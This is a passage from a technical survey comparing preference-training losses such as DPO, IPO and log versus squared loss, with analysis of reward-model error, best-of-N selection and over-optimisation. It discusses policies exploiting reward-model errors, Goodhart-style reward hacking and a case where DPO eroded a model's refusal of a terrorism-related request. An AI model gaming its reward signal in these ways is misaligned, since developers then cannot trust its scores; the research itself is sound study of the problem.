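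DPO's result describes the end of an endless training run. If h starts at zero, the earlier formula for the growth of a gap over n small steps of size η becomes

βh + e^(βh) ≈ β²ηn + 1

The table shows how often the policy still writes B.

| Penalty strength (β or τ) | DPO, ηn = 100 | DPO, ηn = 10,000 | IPO at its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | about 10⁻¹⁸% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 38% |
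| 10 | 28% | 20% | 49% |

A strong penalty can delay DPO's collapse for a very long time, but it doesn't prevent it.

Small samples of judgements are often unanimous, even though people rarely all agree. If 80% of judges prefer A, three judgements all favour A 51% of the time, and a single judgement is always unanimous. With unlimited judgements at q = 0.8, a policy trained with DPO would produce A 80% of the time at β = 1, and one trained with IPO would produce it 57% of the time at τ = 1. If the sample unanimously favours A, these figures rise to 100% and 62%.

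Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on three responses, where the first beat both others and the second beat the third. They trained a policy with one parameter per response for 18,000 steps, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. DPO put all its probability on the first response at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong. DPO also pushes a response's probability to zero if that response never wins. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues expect this to be the more common problem in real data, where many responses appear only once.

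Another of their examples is less convincing. One of four responses beats each of the others 75% of the time. IPO chose that response, but DPO chose one that beats one opponent 99% of the time and loses to the other two 75% of the time. If all pairs are equally common, log loss ranks responses by total wins, and the first response has more (2.25 expected wins, compared with 1.49), so DPO's choice must have come from the sampling or the training rather than from the loss's minimum.

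They also explain why RLHF with a separate reward model may be less affected. Developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite when the KL penalty is applied. DPO has no second stage, so it relies on early stopping alone to keep its implicit scores finite.

### A collapse in one experiment but not in another

Agarwal and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect trouble from log loss. Let π* be the policy that minimises the expected loss on every pair, and let ε be the trained policy's excess loss. They prove that

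average KL(π*, π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^R / 2)(Cε/c)

Here c is the curvature of the loss around its minimum, C measures how poorly the dataset covers the responses that π* produces, and R limits the size of the log-ratio gaps. Squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, while the curvature of log loss shrinks exponentially as the gap grows. The policy can therefore have a large error even when its excess log loss is small.

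The bound does not directly compare the losses, because each loss has its own π* and training may reach a different ε under each. For IPO, π* fits the data only if preferences follow the less realistic linear model. But the factor e^R is a reason for caution about any method that lets its gaps grow.

Their experiment used a T5 language model with 770 million parameters and the TL;DR dataset of Reddit posts, each with two summaries and a human judgement. The researchers first trained the model to imitate the preferred summaries, then ran 20,000 steps of preference training with 32 comparisons per step. Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the resulting summaries with those of the initial model. DPO's win rate peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. IPO's win rate rose about as fast at first, then stayed near its peak.

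At the end of training, the average log-ratio gap was 73.2 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO, which means that DPO had multiplied the odds in favour of the winner by about 10³² and IPO by about 110. The researchers estimated the curvature of the loss with respect to βh at these gaps as 0.00066 for DPO and 2.0 for IPO.

Part of the difference in gaps comes from the penalties, since the reported runs used β = 0.1 for DPO and 0.5 for IPO. If 85% of judges prefer a response, the ideal log-ratio gap is 17.3 for DPO at β = 0.1 but only 1.4 for IPO at β = 0.5. DPO's average gap of 73.2 was still much too large. It corresponds to a reward gap of 7.3, or 99.93% agreement among judges, which is implausible for summaries. IPO also overshot its target, which is 2 at β = 0.5.

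Tang and colleagues found no such advantage for squared loss on the same summarisation task. In their main test, an 11-billion-parameter preference model, rather than human judges, relabelled the training data and evaluated the results. They trained smaller T5 policies with each of the six losses in the table above, with β ranging from 0.01 to 100. As the KL divergence from the initial model grew, quality rose and then fell under every loss. The peaks were similar in height and came at similar divergences. The losses differed mainly in their best β, which was about 1 for the two squared losses on gaps (ordinary and truncated) and about 10 for most of the others.

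### What explains the disagreement?

The range of penalties tested may explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. Agarwal and colleagues tried only β = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, while log loss did best at about 10 in Tang and colleagues' main test, so Agarwal and colleagues' results don't show whether a much stronger penalty would have prevented the collapse. But in a second test, with the original human labels and the language model PaLM-2 as the judge, Tang and colleagues found the best results at β between 0.1 and 1 for every loss. Agarwal and colleagues also got their best log-loss results at 0.1, the weakest penalty they tried.

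The number of steps doesn't explain it either, because both groups report runs of 20,000 steps. But Agarwal and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, while Tang and colleagues used 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵. With the same kind of optimiser, the higher rate could move a policy roughly three to ten times as far. Agarwal and colleagues also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 2,000 steps, and DPO's performance peaked just as the rate reached its full value. A smaller learning rate might have delayed the collapse or kept it from happening during the run.

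How the groups summarised their results matters at least as much. Tang and colleagues evaluated a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, pooled checkpoints from different stages of training, and used the 90th percentile for each β to estimate the best achievable performance. By this measure, a loss that peaks early then collapses can look as good as one that peaks and stays there. Agarwal and colleagues plotted performance over time, which shows the collapse.

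The evaluation may have exaggerated the collapse, however, because the prompt told Gemini, the judge, to prefer "very short" summaries, and earlier work found that DPO's responses get longer during training. Length alone is unlikely to explain the collapse, because the log-probabilities of both training responses also fell sharply.

The two experiments are therefore compatible. DPO and IPO reach similar quality with a well-chosen β and checkpoint, but IPO loses less quality when a developer trains for too long or with too large a step size. This matters because choosing a good checkpoint requires a reliable way to judge new responses. The training loss doesn't provide one, since it keeps falling while quality gets worse.

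Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, report results that fall between the other two. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR using DPO, IPO and SLiC, testing seven values of β for each method, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset. All three methods showed over-optimisation, meaning that quality fell when the policy moved too far from the reference policy. With weak penalties, most runs were at their best after a quarter of one pass through the data, so repeated use of the same labels can't be the only cause of the decline.

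DPO and SLiC performed similarly, while IPO seemed less prone to over-optimisation, with little or none in the largest model. But IPO also moved the policy less far from the reference model at the same β, as expected from its stronger built-in penalty, so some of its advantage may come from the scale of β. SLiC's hinge loss stops widening the gap between a pair of responses once it reaches its target, yet SLiC performed much like DPO. Keeping the gaps finite on the training pairs was apparently not enough to prevent over-optimisation.

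The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher divergences than the larger models and deteriorated almost immediately under every loss. Smaller models also relied more on response length, a simple feature that often distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation.

### One target for every pair

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, objects that IPO sets the same target for every pair. The target is a reward gap of ½ between the two responses, which corresponds to 62% agreement under the Bradley–Terry model. This is too large for pairs where judges are nearly evenly split and too small for pairs where one response is clearly better.

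The objection applies to individual labels rather than to IPO's expected loss. With many judgements per pair, IPO's gap is proportional to 2q − 1, as shown earlier, so it reflects the size of the majority. But when every pair has one label and the network can fit them all, each pair ends up with the same gap. DPO doesn't solve this either, because it then pushes every gap towards infinity.

Rho's remedy is to fit an ordinary reward model first and use its reward gaps to reweight the DPO loss, giving close pairs more weight and easy ones less. With a 7-billion-parameter model on TL;DR, this beat DPO, IPO and a version of DPO that adjusts β for each batch. It beat the last of these, the strongest competitor, by about 5% at standard sampling temperatures. The method seems reasonable, but it requires training a reward model, and avoiding that was one of the main attractions of direct fitting.

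Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, criticize DPO, IPO and the rest of the family more broadly. They consider a reference policy that is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others, and prove that, under mild assumptions, any of these losses that improves the policy on the poor prompts must make it worse where it was ideal. This is because the losses depend on the policy only through h, and for almost any set of preferences, moving h away from zero can reduce them.

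For example, suppose 70% of people prefer A and the ideal policy produces A 70% of the time, as the reference policy already does. DPO at β = 1 raises this to 84%, and IPO at τ = 1 raises it to 74%. A stronger penalty reduces this error, but it also reduces the improvement on prompts where the reference policy does need to change.

Whether the move from 70% to 84% is harmful depends on the developer's aim. A policy meant to reflect the range of people's tastes should stay at 70%, but one meant to maximise the win rate should write A more often. RLHF with the same rewards would also move to 84%, since it has the same best policy as DPO. The theorem is therefore an objection to this way of combining rewards with a penalty, and gives no strong reason to prefer one loss over another.

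### Why the winner can become less likely

A loss on h controls only the relative probability of two responses. Training can therefore widen the gap between them while making both less likely, as long as the probability of the less preferred response falls faster. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred response becomes less likely. It describes an example from Razin and colleagues, in which the language model Gemma-2B-it initially refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. DPO training moved probability away from refusals and could make the model comply.

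Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, trace the effect to the gradients. Let a be the gradient of log π(A) with respect to the policy's parameters, and b the gradient of log π(B). If A won, a step of DPO or IPO moves the parameters in the direction a − b, multiplied by a number that depends on the loss. For a small step, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

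|a|² − a·b for the winner, and a·b − |b|² for the loser

Suppose a has length 1, b has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Then a·b = 1.2, so the winner changes by −0.2 and the loser by −2.8. The gap between winner and loser widens by 2.6, although the winner has become less likely.

Switching from DPO to IPO changes only the multiplier. For a pair below IPO's target, both losses push in the same direction, so IPO can't prevent the winner's log-probability from falling. It can stop the fall earlier, because its multiplier reaches zero at the target. This fits Agarwal and colleagues' observation that the log-probabilities of winners and losers fell under both losses, but much less under IPO.

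Chen and colleagues propose giving the loser's gradient a different weight from the winner's. In the example, any weight between 0.3 and 0.83 on the loser's gradient would lower the loser's probability without lowering the winner's. Their method adjusts the weights during training and can be added to existing losses. It often kept the winner's probability from falling and improved performance on other benchmarks in several settings.

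The winner's probability is especially likely to fall when the two responses are similar, because a and b then point in nearly the same direction. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that DPO can cause such a fall. In its experiment, the winner's probability rose slowly and then fell, while the loser's fell throughout. Interference between pairs can also lower the winner's probability. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on a single pair made the winner and responses of similar meaning more likely. When many pairs were trained on together, updates for one pair affected related responses in others, which could make a winner less likely.

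These causes need different remedies. Razin and colleagues found that removing pairs whose responses had similar internal representations could work better than adding a term that rewards imitating the preferred responses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead replaces the KL divergence in the objective from which DPO is derived. Neither remedy replaces log loss with squared loss.

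A policy can improve even as the preferred responses become moderately less likely. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers usually train the reference policy to imitate these responses first. If it already produces them about as often as they occur in the data, almost any change to the policy must lower their average log-probability. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, quality first rose as the preferred responses became less likely, then declined. A sharp drop like the one Agarwal and colleagues saw under log loss is still a warning sign.

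### Where the lost probability goes

If both responses in a pair become less likely, some other response must become more likely. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three responses and two labels, one favouring A over B and the other B over A. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. A policy that writes A half the time and B half the time satisfies this, but so does one that always writes the third response, which neither label covers. They also trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences, and DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

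IPO's finite target doesn't prevent a policy from shifting probability to a bad response that is absent from the comparisons. Suppose A always beats B, and the reference policy produces A and B 45% of the time each and an awful response C the remaining 10%. A policy that produces A 6.2% of the time, B 3.8% and C 90% has a log-ratio gap of 0.5 between A and B, which is IPO's target at τ = 1. Its loss is zero, the lowest possible value, because C never enters the calculation.

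The KL penalty in reinforcement learning would penalize this change, because it averages over the policy's own outputs. The divergence from the reference policy is about 1.8, because C has become nine times as common. Direct fitting has no term that measures this divergence unless the developer adds one. Tang and colleagues show that its built-in restraint is roughly a penalty on h² over the pairs in the dataset. In their experiments, this quantity tracked the KL divergence well while the policy stayed near the reference, but much less well under weak penalties. A separate reward model may also fail here by wrongly giving C a high score.

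Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, use this gap in the data to explain why a lower loss need not mean a higher win rate. A policy can get better at ranking the pairs in the dataset while writing more bad responses that the dataset doesn't contain. Training on fresh responses from the current policy would reduce the problem but not remove it for DPO, because log loss measures how well the policy predicts the judgements rather than how often its responses win. They recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate. Rafailov and colleagues' results support this advice. Within a given model size, neither the loss nor the share of comparisons ranked correctly predicted the quality of the policy's summaries.

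### When does DPO match reward-based training?

As the first section explained, DPO has the same best policy as RLHF with a reward model fitted by log loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that this holds even when giving each response a single score can't reproduce the preferences, as long as log loss has a finite minimum, which it doesn't when one response always wins.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence also needs a good reference policy. They point out that DPO training raises the odds of the preferred response only relative to the reference policy, so a policy can satisfy the DPO objective and still favour the response that people like less. Suppose the reference policy writes B 100 times as often as A, although 73% of judges prefer A. At β = 1, the best DPO policy multiplies the odds of A over B by 2.72, so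 B is still about 37 times as likely as A.

This is a useful warning, but it doesn't show that the two methods have different best policies. RLHF with the correct reward gap of 1 and the same penalty also leaves B 37 times as likely, according to Yang and colleagues' own formula for the best RLHF policy. Neither method guarantees that the trained policy will favour the response most people prefer. Yang and colleagues propose adding a constraint that enforces this preference, which makes sense if the reference policy is bad enough and the developer trusts the labels.

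In practice, the two methods differ because training does not reach the best policy. Zhang and Ranganath trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two dialogue datasets using DPO, RLHF and fine-tuning on winners. They then compared each method's win rate with the rate predicted for its ideal policy. Fine-tuning came close to its predicted rate, as did DPO with a strong penalty, but DPO with a weak penalty and RLHF fell well short of theirs. RLHF still fell short when they replaced the learned reward model with the exact preference probabilities.

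The same experiments also varied the reward scale in reinforcement learning, so they help show whether the choice matters more in direct fitting. One version used log-odds, the scale behind DPO, and another used the probability of winning, the scale behind IPO. On the OpenAssistant dataset with a learned reward model, log-odds did at least as well at all four penalty strengths. With exact preference probabilities, the probability of winning did better at all four. Across all settings, no scale was consistently better, and how well the optimiser had minimised its training loss predicted the win rate better than the choice of scale did.

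This comparison varied the reward scale rather than the loss used to fit a reward model, and the results were noisy. Still, it showed nothing like the consistent difference in stability that Agarwal and colleagues found between DPO and IPO. The loss seems to matter more when a policy is fitted directly, mainly because it also has to keep the policy from moving too far.

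## Which errors in a reward model lead to bad choices?

An error in a reward model does harm only if it changes what a system does. The usual measure of that harm is regret, the true reward of the best available response minus that of the response the system picks. Comparisons alone can't establish that every response has a true reward, so researchers who use this measure assume it.

Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 3. A reward model that doubles every score gives them 2, 4 and 6. Its mean squared error is 4.67, but it ranks the third response first, so the regret is zero. Another reward model gives them 1, 2.6 and 2.5. Its mean squared error is only 0.20, but it ranks the second response first, and the regret is 1.

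Doubling the scores is harmless here because the system picks the highest-scoring response. It would matter under a KL penalty, where it has the same effect as halving β.

### Why absolute error predicts regret better than squared error

Let A be the best response, B the response with the highest score, r the true reward and r̂ the score. The regret is

r(A) − r(B) = [r(A) − r̂(A)] + [r̂(A) − r̂(B)] + [r̂(B) − r(B)]

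The middle bracket can't be positive, because B has the highest score. Dropping it gives

regret ≤ |r(A) − r̂(A)| + |r̂(B) − r(B)|

For the second reward model above, the bound is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, slightly more than the actual regret of 1. The average regret over prompts is at most the mean absolute error on the best responses plus the mean absolute error on the chosen ones.

The mean absolute error is never larger than the root mean squared error, so a bound based on squared error also holds, but it is looser. If a reward model's scores are wrong by 1 on 1% of prompts and exact on the rest, the mean absolute error is 0.01 and the root mean squared error is 0.1. The resulting upper bound on average regret is 0.02 with the absolute error and 0.2 with the squared error.

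*Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to recommend mean absolute error for measuring how accurate a model is when it is used to make decisions. It does not recommend absolute loss for training, because when rewards are noisy, the prediction that minimises absolute loss is the median reward, while good decisions depend on the mean. For example, if an action gives a reward of 1 in 40% of cases and 0 otherwise, its median reward is 0 and its mean is 0.4. Someone relying on a model trained with absolute loss would instead choose an action that always gives 0.3.

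Log loss and squared loss both recover the mean from unlimited data, so the question is which of them gives a smaller absolute error from limited data. Ayoub and colleagues consider K actions with rewards between 0 and 1, where the data show the reward of every action in each of n situations. Adapting a result by Foster and Krishnamurthy, they prove that if the true model is among the candidates, then with probability 1 − δ the regret after training with log loss is at most

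16 √( 2(1 − v*)KL / n ) + 136KL / n

where v* is the average reward of the best policy and L is the logarithm of the number of candidate models divided by δ. If the best policy nearly always gets the maximum reward, 1 − v* is close to zero and the first term almost disappears. The bound then shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. The constants are too large for the bound to say much about small datasets. With two actions, 1,000 candidate models, 1,000 situations and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is about 2.7, although regret can never exceed 1.

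One of their constructions shows that squared loss can miss the faster rate. With n = 100, a common situation makes up 99% of cases and always gives a reward of 0.995, while a rare one gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The true model predicts 0.995 for the common situation and 0.5 for the rare one, and the only other candidate, a false model, predicts 0.962 and 0. At least 18% of the time, the rare situation appears exactly once in the data and gives 0. The true model then has a total squared loss of 0.25, all from that one case, while the false model has 0.11, so squared loss selects the false model. Log loss selects the true one, because the false model's log loss is 0.69 lower on the rare case but 2.35 higher over the other 99. Log loss penalises small errors near 1 much more heavily than squared loss does, which also made it more efficient on near-certain comparisons.

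In their small experiment, a program had to keep a pendulum upright by pushing it left or right. It learned from episodes of random pushes, which typically ended in a fall after six steps, and used regression to estimate the future reward of each action. The researchers counted how often the learned policy let the pendulum fall within 3,000 steps, averaged over 45 datasets. With a simple set of features, policies trained with log loss, or with a version of it that has several categories, failed less often than those trained with squared loss. With a richer set, all three losses gave about equally good results, though learning was fastest with log loss. According to the theory, log loss has the advantage when a perfect policy exists, as one does in this task.

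These results support training with log loss, but on numerical rewards rather than comparisons. A reward gap has no maximum, so 1 − v* has no direct counterpart in a Bradley–Terry model. The closest match would be a case where a developer compares every response with the same baseline and wants the highest win rate, since each judgement is then a reward of 0 or 1. But K would be the number of possible responses, which for a language model is so large that the bound is uninformative.

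### The chosen response is usually overrated

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. This causes selection error, since a response can get the highest score because it is good or because it is overrated.

Suppose all N responses are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors. The highest-scoring response is then the one with the largest error. On average, the largest of 16 such errors is 1.77 standard deviations above zero (Hu and Tang, 2026, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*), and the largest of 100 is 2.51. This average grows slowly as N increases further. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites the classical limit of √(2 log N), which is below 5.3 even for a million responses.

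The regret in this example is zero because every choice is equally good. The harm comes if the developer treats the winning scores as a measure of quality and concludes that the system has improved.

If the responses do differ, part of the winner's advantage is real. Suppose the true rewards and the errors are both normal, with standard deviations s and e. Hu and Tang give the real share of the advantage as s² / (s² + e²). With s = e = 1 and N = 16, the winner's score is on average 2.50 above the mean, and half of that, 1.25, is real. Choosing with a perfect reward model would gain 1.77, so the regret is 0.52. At N = 100 the real gain rises to 1.77, but the regret also rises, to 0.73, because the best of the 100 responses is better too. With errors of this kind, a larger N never makes the outcome worse on average.

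Hu and Tang measured selection error in a related setting, where Qwen language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small test set. The final score exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the bias on average, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

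That remedy is harder to apply to a reward model, because scoring the same response again produces the same error. The developer needs new human judgements of the chosen responses, or at least a second reward model trained on other data.

### Uneven errors can make selection worse than chance

Errors of the same size on every response limit the benefit of selection. If the errors are larger on bad responses than on good ones, selection can do harm.

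Suppose half the responses have a true reward of 1 and scoring errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other half have a true reward of 0 and scoring errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero in both halves.

| Responses drawn, half of each kind | Average true reward of the chosen response |
|---|---|
| 1, at random | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.18 |
| 100 | about 0.001 |

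Given one good and one bad response, the reward model picks the good one 69% of the time. Given eight of each, it usually picks a bad one, because the highest score among the bad responses averages 2.8, compared with 1.7 among the good ones. A developer who tested this reward model only on pairs would conclude it was useful.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If the errors are normal but their size depends on the true reward, then as N grows, the true reward of the candidate that best-of-N picks approaches the level at which the errors are largest. If that level is below average, best-of-N ends up worse than choosing at random. In one of the paper's simulations, quality fell as N grew even though the scores ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly.

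Reward models are less accurate for some responses than for others, for several reasons. Log-odds are much less precise for near-certain preferences than for evenly split ones, and unusual responses may resemble nothing in the training data. Despite the imprecision of log-odds, best-of-N picks the same response with log-odds as with linear gaps if judges compare every response with the same baseline, because both scales then rank the responses in the same order. Log-odds still overrate the winner by more.

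Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of responses was less accurate than the average response. All six were on a Python programming benchmark. On that benchmark, accuracy with one reward model peaked at N = 2 responses and fell 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. With three others, accuracy dropped as soon as there was more than one response to choose from, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points. The other four tasks showed no such failures, so failures from uneven errors seem to be concentrated rather than general, at least up to N = 32.

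Two measurements predicted well where limiting N would help on held-out data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from accuracy among the top-scoring responses scored 0.983, and predictions from ordinary accuracy at ranking pairs scored 0.972, a difference within the margin of error. The simulation shows that ranking accuracy can miss the problem, but it was a good warning sign on these reward models.

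### Squared error or pairwise disagreement?

Best-of-N returns any given response at most N times as often as the reference policy does, so errors that are rare under the reference policy can become up to N times as common among the chosen responses.

Suppose a reward model is exact except on one response in a thousand, which is worthless but gets the top score of 1. Its mean squared error is 0.001. Best-of-N returns a worthless response whenever one appears among the N candidates, which happens 1.6% of the time at N = 16, 9.5% at N = 100 and 63% at N = 1,000.

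*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off with a bound on regret that has two terms. One shrinks with N, since more candidates are more likely to include a good one. The other grows as √(Nε²), where ε² is the mean squared error on the reference policy's responses, and the paper constructs cases where regret grows at that rate. In the example, the growing term is 0.13 at N = 16, far above the actual 0.016. Multiplying the mean absolute error by N gives almost exactly 0.016. In other cases, squared error can give the tighter bound. If every score were off by 0.01, then at N = 100 the absolute-error bound would be 1 and the squared-error bound 0.1.

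Huang and colleagues prove that, by their measure, best-of-N can fall short of what is achievable even with the best choice of N. Their alternative draws a response with a probability that rises linearly with how far its score exceeds a threshold, instead of always taking the top-scoring response. In one test on school mathematics problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, but the alternative's did not fall.

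Sriraman and Block object that squared error depends on the scale of the scores, which best-of-N ignores. They replace it with pairwise disagreement, their measure of how often a reward model orders two typical responses wrongly. They also replace average true reward with the win rate against the reference policy. With disagreement ε, the part of the regret bound due to errors in the reward model is proportional to

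Nε log(1/ε)

It still grows with N, so a large N remains risky. But with a well-chosen N, no method that only samples and scores responses can do better by more than a logarithmic factor. This helps explain why such a simple method works well in practice. According to Sriraman and Block, a well-tuned best-of-N mostly outperformed the alternative in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, either in quality or the number of samples needed.

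As a safeguard, they also propose drawing N responses and returning a random one from the top N/M, which limits selection to a factor of M. With M = 16 and N = 1,600, the response comes from the top 100. In the example, one or two of those 100 would typically be worthless, so the risk stays near 1.6% however many responses the developer draws.

Under pairwise disagreement, a model trained with log loss and one trained with squared loss on gaps differ only where they rank responses differently. The measure doesn't account for how bad a mistake is. Suppose the worthless response in a thousand is instead a catastrophe with a true reward of −1,000. Pairwise disagreement is the same, and the mistake lowers the win rate at N = 16 by less than two percentage points, but it lowers the average true reward by about 16. Win rate is therefore the wrong target for a developer worried about rare, serious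 harm. Sriraman and Block prove that low pairwise disagreement cannot guarantee low regret in average reward.

A reward model with low squared error can also lead to bad choices when it can't represent the truth. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) fits a straight line to outcomes of treatments spread evenly between 0 and 1. The line predicts the best outcome for the highest treatment, 1, whose true outcome is zero. This can happen even if the mean squared error on past data is arbitrarily small, because choosing the treatment with the highest predicted outcome puts every decision in the one region where the line is wrong. Neither more data of the same kind nor testing on held-out data would reveal the problem.

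### When a few errors are enormous

A KL penalty is meant to keep a policy where the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

Suppose the reference policy's responses score above t with probability t⁻³. A new policy could write such responses 10/t of the time and otherwise behave as before, which would raise its average score by at least about 10. At t = 1,000, it writes them 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.15. At t = 1,000,000, it writes them once in 100,000 responses, and the divergence is only 0.0003. As t grows, the KL penalty approaches zero, but the policy still gains about as much in score. If the extreme scores are pure error, the new policy is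 no better than the old one. With exponentially distributed scores, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 however large t was, and with normally distributed scores the required divergence would grow with t.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the average true reward without limit. For best-of-N with a bounded true reward, Gui and colleagues found that as N grows, quality keeps rising towards the maximum if the errors are normal, levels off if they have exponential tails, and eventually returns to the average of a random response if they are heavy-tailed.

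To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the reward model Starling 7B. The scores looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Writing the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03, so it was useless for exploiting the reward model. These results are reassuring about those two models, though a stronger search might find a sequence that exploits the reward model more effectively.

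Light-tailed errors can still lead to bad choices if they depend on the true reward. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, true rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Responses within one standard deviation of the mean have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the rest have none. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet selecting for ever higher scores eventually gains nothing, because the highest scores go to mediocre responses with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why earlier experiments found quality falling under heavy optimisation even though reward models seem to have light tails.

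A bounded reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but the choice of loss doesn't guarantee one. Squared loss on gaps gives bounded scores to responses that have their own freely fitted score, but a neural network trained with any of the losses can still extrapolate to a huge score on an unfamiliar response. Limiting the output directly is more reliable, but it ignores real differences beyond the limit. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead replaces the KL divergence penalty with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability more severely. It proves that the average score then stays finite for a broad class of heavy tails.

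### A loss built from the cost of mistakes

If regret is what matters, why not train on it directly? Hummel and McAfee (2017), in *Loss Functions for Predicted Click-Through Rates in Auctions for Online Advertising*, did this for a decision whose costs are unusually clear. An advertiser offers b for each click, and the auction values the ad at b times its predicted chance of a click. If the true chance is q and the prediction is p, the expected cost of the error is

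∫ (x − bq) g(x) dx, from bq to bp

where g is the distribution of the highest competing bid x. For example, suppose an advertiser bids $1 and the auction predicts a 3% chance of a click when the truth is 2%. The error matters only if the best competing ad is worth between 2 and 3 cents, and then it costs at most 1 cent. This is Levinstein's average over decision thresholds, with the competing bids as the weights. If those bids are uniformly distributed, the result is squared error. With realistic bids, large errors cost hardly more than moderate ones, because an ad that is already certain to win can't win by more.

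The loss is proper, so with a correct model and unlimited data it gives the same predictions as log loss. It can help only when the model can't match the true probabilities. Hummel and McAfee simulated such cases with unlimited data, using a convex approximation because the exact loss is hard to minimise. In their most realistic setting, the new loss raised the total value of the displayed ads by 0.013% on average compared with log loss. Even with prediction errors above 100%, the gain never exceeded 0.14%.

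By a rough calculation, changing a prediction by 10% changes the winner in about one auction in ten, and the average gain in those auctions is about 5%. Improving every prediction by 10% would therefore produce a total gain of only about half a percent. The gain from a new loss is much smaller, because it improves some predictions but makes others worse.

They also tested it on live traffic in Google's AdSense, where the estimated gain was 0.03% (95% confidence interval −0.56% to 0.61%). Detecting an effect as small as the simulated ones would have taken more than 400 times as much traffic.

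This is a reason not to expect much from a cleverly designed loss, but errors do less harm in the auction than in reward modelling. Hummel and McAfee assume that competing bids carry no information about the error in a prediction, and each error can change only one auction at a time. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning search for high scores, so they tend to find the reward model's errors. A loss that reduced errors among the top-scoring responses might therefore bring larger gains than these figures show, but it would need comparisons that include such responses.

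## What have direct tests on reward models found?

The simplest way to compare losses is to train the same reward model with each one and count how often it scores the better of two responses higher. The benchmark most often used for this, RewardBench, has 2,985 pairs in four categories. Chat pairs a good response with a bad one, and Chat Hard pairs a great response with a good one. Safety includes pairs in which one response refuses an unsafe request and the other complies, and Reasoning covers mathematics and code. The overall score is the average of the four accuracies.

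### Eight losses on the same comparisons

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, used about 82,000 pairs to train a reward model with each of eight losses, starting from Gemma-2-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters. In the table, A is the winner, B is the loser and p = σ(Δ). These papers call log loss the Bradley–Terry loss.

| Loss | Formula | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
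|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −log p | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Log loss with temperature | −log σ(Δ/T) | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal loss | −(1 − p)^γ log p | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal loss with penalty | −(1 − 2 max(p − ½, 0))^γ log p | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge loss | max(0, m − Δ) | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | (1 − p^k)/k, with k > 1 | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
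| Squared loss on gaps | (Δ − m)² | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Separate classification | −log σ(r(A)) − log(1 − σ(r(B))) | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

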